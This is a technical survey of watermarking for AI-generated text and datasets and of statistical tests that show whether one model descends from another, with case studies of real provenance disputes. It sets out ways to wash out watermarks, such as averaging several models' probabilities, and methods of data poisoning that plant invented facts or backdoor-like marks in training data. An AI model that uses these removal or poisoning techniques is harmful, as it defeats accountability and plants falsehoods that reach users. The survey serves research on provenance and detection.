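The two main theorems can both apply to the same model. An attacker could take an essay from a model with noisy biases and edit it until the watermark disappears, as Zhang and colleagues describe. Under Christ and colleagues' theorem, the model itself would still carry the watermark, provided the attacker did not know the original biases.

A random walk could in principle work on the weights too, with the attacker changing the biases at random and keeping only the versions that still write well. Christ and colleagues' theorem rules this out by limiting the attacker's knowledge, because a perfect measure of quality would reveal where the original model is. In their mathematical model, quality depends only on distance from the original. An attacker who could measure quality exactly could adjust one bias at a time, see whether the model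 improved, and find the right direction for all 50,000. Real quality tests are far too noisy to detect such small changes one at a time, though an attacker might learn something by testing many at once.

A watermark's robustness therefore depends mainly on how well the attacker can recognise a good output or model without already having an equally good unmarked one. The negative theorem assumes the attacker can do this well, and the positive theorem assumes they know very little. Better AI judges bring real attackers closer to the negative theorem's assumption.

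### Attackers who need no removal

Christ and colleagues state that any robustness theorem is limited by the fact that an attacker who can train a model of equal quality has no reason to remove a watermark from somebody else's. Training is unnecessary if a good enough unmarked model is free to download. A student who wants an unmarked essay, for example, can use that model instead. Gloaguen and colleagues warned in 2025 that open-weight models had almost caught up with the best closed ones.

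If every good model carried a watermark, the attacker could combine several. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Ensembles Wash Away Watermarks*, average the models' probabilities for each next token. If the providers choose their watermarks independently, one model's watermark may favour a word that another's disfavours, and the effects tend to cancel out. The theorem assumes that the watermarks are small, have no average preference for any word, and alter probabilities that would otherwise be much the same. With *N* models, the remaining error is at most about

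√(log(vocabulary size/failure probability)/*N*) + a small term for the strength of the watermarks.

For three models and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this bound is greater than 1 at 95% confidence. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing for so few models. The evidence for three models comes from experiments in which Wu and colleagues combined models of about eight billion parameters. Across six kinds of watermark, detection scores during generation fell from between 5 and 300 to below 2, while detection required a score of 4.

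In a separate test on the finished text, the detection rate fell below 50% at a 5% false-positive rate. Wu and colleagues call this statistically undetectable. That is too strong, because an owner could still combine evidence from many texts.

The attack also needs each model's probabilities, which a service that returns only finished text does not reveal. It failed when all three models used the same watermark, because averaging then preserved the shared preference. Rival companies would have to agree on such a watermark and keep its key secret. Even then, it would not help detect text from a model whose developer had not joined the agreement.

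## Experiments on watermarking datasets

A language model trained on watermarked text can pick up the watermark. Suppose a supplier sells ten thousand insurance questions and suspects that another firm has trained a model on a leaked copy. If the supplier watermarked the questions before selling them, it can look for traces of the watermark in the firm's model.

Such a test usually produces a p-value, the probability of finding at least as strong a trace in a model that never saw the marked data. A supplier that accuses every firm whose model yields a p-value below 0.05 will wrongly accuse about 5% of the innocent firms.

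### Marked images

A classifier learns to ignore an ordinary image watermark because the watermark does not help it sort the images. *Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) makes the mark slightly helpful for sorting. A classifier converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, and compares them with a set of weights for each class. The dataset's owner picks a secret random direction for each class and slightly changes the pixels of that class's images to shift their features in that direction. Training on these images then tilts the class's weights the same way.

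To test a suspect model, the owner measures the cosine similarity between each class's weights and that class's secret direction. The similarity is 1 if they point the same way. In an unrelated model with 512 features, it averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.044, so a similarity of 0.05 in one class is weak evidence (p = 0.13), but the same similarity in all 1,000 classes would be overwhelming evidence. The test combines the classes' p-values using Fisher's method, which compares −2Σ ln pᵢ with its known distribution for unrelated models.

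When 1% of the training images carried the mark, a test for the mark on a classifier trained from scratch on ImageNet gave a p-value below 0.0001. The classifier's accuracy changed by about 0.1 percentage points. The test requires the model's weights. A dataset owner who can see only the model's scores can instead check whether the model makes smaller errors on the marked images than on the originals.

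*Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tests whether a model was trained on a dataset using only the model's ten most likely labels for an image. The dataset's owner creates ten images of random noise, gives each a random label, and keeps the images and labels secret. The owner then alters some real photographs so that a model trained on them is more likely to give the noise images their secret labels. For each noise image, a model that wasn't trained on the altered photographs and has 1,000 possible labels has a 1% chance of including the secret label in its top ten.

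The researchers altered 0.1% of ImageNet, or about 1,300 photographs. Models trained on the altered dataset included the right label for an average of 8.75 of the ten noise images, and were as accurate as models trained on clean data. An unrelated model would match eight or more about 4 times in 10^15. But the method failed when they altered only 0.01% of the photographs. It also worked poorly when the suspect model's network type and training recipe differed from those the owner had used to prepare the marks. Such models matched only about one of the ten noise images, and an unrelated model would do as well almost 10% of the time.

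### Fine-tuning on rewritten text

*Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes TRACE, which marks a text dataset by having a language model rewrite every example. A secret key influences the model's choice of words through SynthID, Google DeepMind's text watermark. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it the dataset's questions and uses the key to score its answers. Unmarked text should score one half on average. The score counts only words that are hard for a second model to predict, because the watermark is strongest there. The test needs only the suspect model's answers.

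TRACE fine-tuned three models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, on four question-and-answer datasets. The p-values ranged from about 10^−172 to 0.05. Further training on 2.9 million unmarked examples raised one p-value from about 10^−94 to 10^−36, which would still be overwhelming evidence.

Such extreme p-values are reliable only if the test is calibrated, and the paper's own check suggests it was not. The team tested 12 combinations of model and dataset without any marked training data. The lowest p-value was 0.10, so there were no false alarms, but five of the 12 were 1.00 to two decimal places, which would almost never happen with a calibrated test. Something pushed those scores well below one half, and a different key might push them above it.

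The rewriting had little effect on how well the models learned school mathematics, but in one medical test it reduced the similarity between a model's answers and the reference answers from 0.62 to 0.50.

### A test on pairs of words

*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) describes a method that changes less of the text. The owner draws 250 secret pairs at random from the dataset's common words, and a language model edits the examples so that more of these pairs appear together. For instance, an edit added the words "found" and "scientists" to a question about what keeps the Moon in orbit, which became "Which is found by scientists to best describe what keeps the Moon circling Earth?" The owner then has the suspect model write 20,000 questions and checks which pairs appear together more often than in the original dataset.

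Suppose there are only 20 possible pairs, of which five are secret. Six of the 20 appear together unusually often in the model's questions, and four of those six are secret. There are 38,760 ways to choose six pairs from 20. Of these, 525 include exactly four secret pairs and 15 include all five. The p-value is therefore (525 + 15)/38,760, or about 0.014.

The real test has more than 100,000 possible pairs. If a tenth of them were unusually common, 250 randomly chosen pairs would include about 25 common ones. Finding 40 would give a p-value of about 0.002, even though no pair would be convincing by itself.

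This calculation is valid for any model because it requires only that the owner drew the pairs at random. The model's answers need not be independent of one another. A dishonest owner could still try a hundred keys and report the best one, so a judge should require a dated commitment to the key, as with a model watermark.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each of three exams. The median p-value was below 0.01 for all 12 combinations of model and exam. At the 5% level, they detected the word-pair mark in 58 of 60 individual tests and TRACE in 36. This comparison comes from a team competing with TRACE's developers, who had reported p-values below one in a million on two of the same exams.

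The researchers then diluted one set of marked questions with abstracts of research papers. The table shows the median p-values:

| Model | No dilution | Marked text 3.3% of tokens | 1.6% | 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.014 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 0.00004 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.19 |
| Gemma, 9 billion | 0.00000003 | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.048 |

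At 3.3%, the p-values for three of the four models were still below 0.01. The larger models retained the watermark better, which is encouraging for dataset owners because most commercial models are even larger.

A language model compared the questions before and after editing and flagged 3% to 5% as no longer having the same correct answer. That is a real drawback for an exam, although the average change in models' scores was at most 0.6 percentage points on the two exams for which the paper gives results.

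### Pretraining

Pretraining is a harder test because one owner's data is usually a tiny part of the corpus. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) plant invented facts in the data. One is about Heritage Pie, a supposed Argentine dish containing pheasant, okra and papaya. A language model writes many different documents about the pie, and the owner adds them to the dataset.

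The owner then measures the suspect model's loss on the planted facts and on 1,000 versions with other countries and ingredients:

z = (loss on the planted facts − average loss on the alternatives)/standard deviation of the alternatives.

A z-score of −1.7 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05. The owner picked the country at random, so a model that was not trained on text about the pie should be no more likely to associate it with Argentina than with France.

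Cui and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters from scratch on 100 million tokens. They could detect the watermark with 256 watermarked documents, close to the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. The watermark weakened when the corpus grew to a billion tokens, whereas the backdoor had not weakened with larger corpora. The difference may be because Cui and colleagues did not also enlarge the model.

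In a larger test, they continued the pretraining of a seven-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens plus 1,000 documents about the pie. The z-score was −5.4 before fine-tuning on trivia questions and −4.6 afterward. When they asked the model about the pie, 76.5% of its answers were correct, so a dataset owner could run this test through an ordinary chatbot. But the documents about the pie came at the end of pretraining, so the model had little further training in which to forget them.

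In *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) ran longer experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They paraphrased documents with a green-list watermark, ran the trained model over the marked text, and counted how often its most likely next token was green. They repeated the count with a million random keys, so a real key with the hundredth-highest score would have a p-value of 0.0001. The test requires the model's prediction at every position, which many commercial services do not provide.

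In fine-tuning, the test could perfectly separate models trained on the marked documents from other models, if there were enough documents and the models saw them repeatedly. In pretraining on 10 billion tokens, one pass over the marked documents, about 0.005% of the total, left no detectable trace. Eight or 16 passes left a clear trace in models trained from scratch, but not in models that started from existing weights. Each setting had only two marked and two unmarked trials. Still, a web page that a developer uses once in pretraining would probably leave a trace too faint to detect.

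One of the two keys used in pretraining tended to give high scores even for models that had never seen the marked data. A p-value based on random keys is correct on average over all keys, but an unlucky key could produce false positives for many similar models. The word-pair test has the same problem. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that owners first try their keys on unrelated models and discard any keys that give high scores.

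The experiments also showed that an owner may not need a watermark. Tests that measure how well a model predicts the original, unmarked documents detected training on them almost perfectly, even after one pass. But these tests need the model's exact probabilities, and often comparable documents or models for calibration. Without such calibration, they do not provide a valid p-value.

### Editing, filtering and regenerating the data

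Light editing does limited damage to the watermark. Huang and colleagues deleted words at random, substituted synonyms or inserted emojis, changing 20% or 30% of the text, before fine-tuning the larger Llama model on it. The average p-value for detection stayed below 0.01 in eight of nine tests. They do not claim that the watermark would survive full rewriting, and they cite the impossibility theorem from *Watermarks in the Sand*.

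Invented facts should withstand paraphrasing better because they do not depend on exact wording. Cui and colleagues found that varying the style of the documents containing these facts weakened the mark only slightly when there were many documents. The documents were also hard to filter out. When the team hid 25 of them among 10 million tokens, they passed two standard duplicate filters and a third filter meant to expose watermarks. One of the duplicate filters removed about half the copies of an older kind of mark that repeats the same passage. However, a developer who learned the invented pie's name could delete every document that mentions it, or block questions about it.

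A thief can also train a model on marked data and release data generated by that model. *RaMark* (Che, Chu and colleagues, 2026) studied this attack on tables of numbers, such as records of house prices. For seven earlier watermarks, a regenerated copy of a marked table had at most a 0.60 chance of scoring higher than an unmarked table, which is little better than guessing.

RaMark embeds its watermark in the relationship between columns. It combines the columns into two secret weighted sums and generates the table so that the average of one sum rises and falls in a wave as the other increases. A new model that learns how the columns are related should reproduce the wave. RaMark scored 0.98 to 1.00 against two diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, and about 0.8 against two other types of generator. The latter two also produced poorer data. On one dataset, a predictor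 trained on their output scored 0.61 to 0.64, compared with 0.70 for one trained on the marked original.

The watermark reduced predictive performance by at most one percentage point, but the simulated thieves did not search for the wave. RaMark works only for generated tables with at least two numerical columns, so it could not protect the insurance questions. A thief could fine-tune a model on those questions, use it to generate new ones, and train a second model on the result. TRACE and the word-pair test can find traces in text from the first model, but it is unclear whether enough of the mark would carry over to the second for them to detect.

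### Harmless poisoning

Watermarking a dataset resembles poisoning because the owner changes training data to give a model a property its developer did not choose. Some dataset watermarks are ordinary backdoors. In *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that an attacker could exploit such a backdoor to control the model's answers.

Researchers have several ways to limit the harm. Radioactive data keeps the correct labels and has no trigger. Data taggants affect a model's answers to random noise, which ordinary users have no reason to submit. A domain watermark teaches a classifier to correctly classify unusual images that other classifiers get wrong.

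Invented facts are harder to justify, because a model that learns them will repeat them to its users. Cui and colleagues propose hiding the documents from visitors to the owner's website and argue that only unauthorised scrapers would be affected, but the scrapers' customers would also receive the false answers. An attacker could use the same method to plant a dangerous falsehood, which might also get past the filters that missed Heritage Pie.

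## Statistical tests of whether one model descends from another

An owner who planted no watermark may still be able to show that a suspect model descends from theirs. A fine-tuned copy keeps traces of the random weights its ancestor had at the start of pretraining, and a separately trained model lacks these traces.

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this into a formal test. The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test can reject, is that the two models' weights are independent. This is true if each model started from its own random weights, even if both then trained on the same data.

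### Shuffling the hidden units

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which are small calculations whose results the layer adds together. Swapping units 7 and 12, along with all their connections, doesn't change the model's answers. Because the starting weights are random and ordinary training methods treat all units alike, the units were equally likely to end up in any other order.

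The tester makes copies of one model with its units in shuffled order and measures how close each copy is to the other model. If the models are independent, the unshuffled original should be no closer than the copies. If one descends from the other, the original should be closer, because units in the descendant still resemble the units in the same positions in the ancestor, and shuffling destroys that resemblance.

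Suppose a layer has four units with one weight each. The weights are 0.9, −0.3, 0.4 and −0.8 in the owner's model, and 0.8, −0.2, 0.5 and −0.7 in the suspect's. The table adds up the squared differences for a few orders of the owner's units:

| Order of the owner's units | Owner's weights | Squared distance from the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (original) | 0.9, −0.3, 0.4, −0.8 | 0.04 |
| 3, 2, 1, 4 | 0.4, −0.3, 0.9, −0.8 | 0.34 |
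| 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.9, −0.8, 0.4, −0.3 | 0.54 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4 | −0.3, 0.9, 0.4, −0.8 | 2.44 |

The original order is the closest of all 24 possible orders. If the models were independent, this would happen one time in 24, so the p-value is about 0.042.

The p-value is exact no matter how the suspect model was trained, but with 99 shuffled copies it can't be lower than 0.01. To get smaller values, Zhu and colleagues also use a shortcut. They pair each unit with a similar one in the other model and measure how closely the pairs follow the original order. Independent models produce random pairs, so the p-value follows from a standard formula. They then combine the results from all the layers using Fisher's method.

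The tests covered all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design as the seven-billion-parameter Llama, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. For those pairs, shuffling gave the lowest p-value it could produce, 0.01, and the shortcut gave values below 10^−307. One of the related models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 but had trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

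A threshold of 0.05 would wrongly link about seven of the 141 unrelated pairs, but related pairs score so low on the shortcut that an owner can set a much stricter threshold.

Comparing the models' predictions was less reliable. By one measure, Llama 2's predictions were closer to those of the first Llama, which started training from different random weights, than to those of Code Llama, which was trained from Llama 2.

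### Changed designs and disguised copies

A thief can defeat the shuffling test by reordering the hidden units of the stolen model, which does not change its outputs. The test also requires both models to have the same architecture. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a pairing test for disguised or redesigned models.

In many language models, each hidden unit uses two separate sets of weights to calculate two values from the same input, then multiplies them. The pairing test matches the units of the two models twice, once by each value, and checks whether the two sets of pairs agree. A thief who reorders one set of weights has to reorder the other in the same way to keep the model working, so the two sets of pairs still agree. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that this is generally true but do not prove it.

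The pairing test does not give an exact p-value, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values would be. All the related pairs among the 21 models scored below 10^−307. The researchers also trained two models that differed only in their random initial weights and the order of their training data. At four points during training, the test gave results between 0.03 and 0.81, so an owner using a 5% threshold would have made one false accusation.

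To simulate a thief, the researchers replaced the hidden units in one layer of Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, with twice as many new units trained from scratch to do the same job. They did this for each of the 32 layers, one at a time, and the test still linked every retrained layer to Llama 2. A thief who retrained all the layers at once might be harder to catch.

None of these tests shows which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. A thief could compare the two models and present the same p-value as the real owner. The owner therefore needs a dated commitment, as with a watermark.

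### Testing the order of the training data

An owner who can reach the suspect model only through a website cannot use weight tests. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the random order of the training data. Language models tend to predict passages from late in training slightly better than earlier ones, because later training partly overwrites earlier learning.

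The owner takes a random sample of training passages, computes the probability that the suspect model assigns to each one, and checks whether passages that came later in training tend to have higher probabilities. If the owner shuffled the data before training, an unrelated model should show no such trend, even if it trained on the same passages.

The correlation is typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. If the correlation is 0.01, testing 10,000 passages gives a result only about one standard deviation above zero, which is weak evidence. A million passages raise that to ten standard deviations, but at 64 tokens each they total 64 million tokens. Comparing the suspect with an unrelated reference model reduces the number of queries about tenfold, because it corrects for passages that are easy or difficult for any model.

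Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other developers had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, two families with public training data. They used 100,000 tokens for each Pythia descendant and 5 million for each OLMo descendant. The p-value was at most 10^−8 for all but six models. Three small Pythia descendants had values above 10^−5 and had also become much worse at predicting the original training text. The researchers regard this as a serious loss of quality, but a model that predicts general text badly can still be good at the task it was fine-tuned for.

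The test needs more queries after long further training. After one OLMo model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, the researchers needed 256 million tokens of queries to get a p-value below 0.0001. The test still works when a website returns only text, because the owner can roughly estimate the probabilities from the answers.

The test also exposed an apparent error in a public provenance record. According to the documentation for one Pythia model, its developers removed duplicates from the training data, but the model's predictions matched the order of the data in the version with duplicates (p = 10^−60).

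An owner who has only a suspect's published text, such as social media posts, can count phrases that also appear in the training data and check whether more of them come from late in training. This test took a lot of text. For an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens and 0.002 with 6.4 million. Another method repeats the last part of training with the data in a different order and checks whether the original model predicts the suspect's text better than the retrained models do. It gave a median p-value of about 0.001 from 640 tokens for a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, but each retraining run used 50 billion tokens.

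An outsider can verify the result only if the owner discloses at least part of the training order. Otherwise, a dishonest owner could see which passages the suspect model predicts best and then claim to have trained on those last. Many companies keep their training data secret for legal or commercial reasons, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only some documents, such as Wikipedia articles. The owner could also publish a dated hash of the training order before the suspect model appears, to rule out an order invented afterward.

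### Disputes over where a model came from

In 2024 the developers of Llama3-V withdrew it after outsiders compared its answers with those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Nasery and colleagues describe Llama3-V as an uncredited derivative of that model. The same year, an anonymous user uploaded miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. It turned out to be a private model that the French company Mistral had shared with early users. Zhu and colleagues later found that miqu's weights were not independent of Llama 2's (p < 10^−307). Using the same test, they found no link between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 (p = 0.57). The test shows that miqu is related to Llama 2 but does not identify who leaked miqu.

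A dispute in July 2025 involved weaker statistics. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. They measured how widely certain weights vary in each layer and compared how this spread changes from the first layer to the last in each model. The average correlation between the two models was 0.927, while most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

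Huawei denied the claim and said it had trained Pangu from scratch on its own chips, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, which also notes that the accusers' analysis had disappeared from GitHub. The high correlation is suspicious, but it is not a p-value, and Yoon and colleagues compared only 12 models, too few to show how often separately trained models have such similar curves. The pairing test would be more informative because its developers built it for models with different designs and checked it on many more unrelated pairs.

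Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports a similar accusation from January 2026. The head of the Korean company Sionic AI accused another Korean company, Upstage, of deriving its Solar Open 100B model from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. The evidence was a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which scale the numbers passing through each layer. Upstage disclosed its training records at a public session the next day, and the accuser apologised the day after that.

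The mistake was to use cosine similarity on numbers that are nearly all positive. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.1, 1.0) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although one goes up where the other goes down. Subtracting each list's average before comparing them gives −1, the lowest possible score. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* made this correction, and the similarity between Solar and GLM fell to 0.01, while a known descendant of GLM still scored about 1.0. Shuffling the weights would also have revealed the problem, because the cosine similarity would have stayed almost as high.

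### How these tests compare with watermarks

| Method | Access to the suspect | Cost | Protection against false accusation | How a thief might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling test | Weights | Comparing the weights | Exact p-value if the owner used ordinary training | Reordering the hidden units |
| Pairing test | Weights | Running both models on sample text | Good results on 141 unrelated pairs, but no guarantee | Perhaps retraining many layers |
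| Training-order test | Probabilities or answers | 100,000 to 256 million tokens in the main tests | Exact p-value if the owner shuffled the data | Extensive further training; perhaps blocking the queries |
| Watermark or planted fingerprint | Weights, answers or text, depending on the method | Changing the model before release | Depends on random secrets and a dated commitment | Fine-tuning, or altering answers on a website |

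The main advantage of descent tests is that they work on models that are already public and don't reduce the models' quality. But a watermark can be much easier to check, since it may take only a few secret questions, while a training-order test needs thousands of passages.

Weight tests can also be fast and require little data. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that checks a seven-billion-parameter model in about two minutes by downloading 100 to 300 megabytes of it. In a test on 15 real models, the tool identified the correct parent for all 13 that had one in the comparison set and made no false match among 107 other pairs. With so few pairs, the true false-positive rate could still be around 3%. Bin Adil and Aamir consider false accusation the worst possible failure, so the tool gives no firm verdict when the evidence is ambiguous.

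### Why distillation passes a weight test

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher, which can transfer much of the teacher's ability without copying any of its weights. If the student starts from its own random weights, it satisfies the null hypothesis of Zhu and colleagues, who explicitly count distilled models as independent. The teacher's answers influence what the student learns but not which hidden unit learns it. In the four-unit example, a student might learn similar weights in any of the 24 orders, so the original order would be no more likely than the others to give the closest match.

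In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) confirmed this distinction with another weight test. On their benchmarks, it perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantized descendants from both distilled and unrelated models. The test is therefore useful for identifying who copied the weights, but it can't give an owner evidence of distillation.

In July 2026, a senior White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026). *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who pointed to a lack of evidence that Moonshot had used distillation. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 from its own random starting weights, comparing the two models' weights could not settle whether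 it used distillation.

Comparing two models' outputs might suggest that one descends from the other. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a method that needs only 250 runs of each model and works even when the models share no weights. Its developers recommend using the results to suggest relationships to investigate further. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant, so similar outputs are weak evidence of copying.

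A watermark in the teacher's text could be stronger evidence, if the teacher's owner added it before the student's developer collected the text. Even a clear trace of it in the student's output would not prove that the developer had queried the teacher directly, since the text might have come from a public web page.
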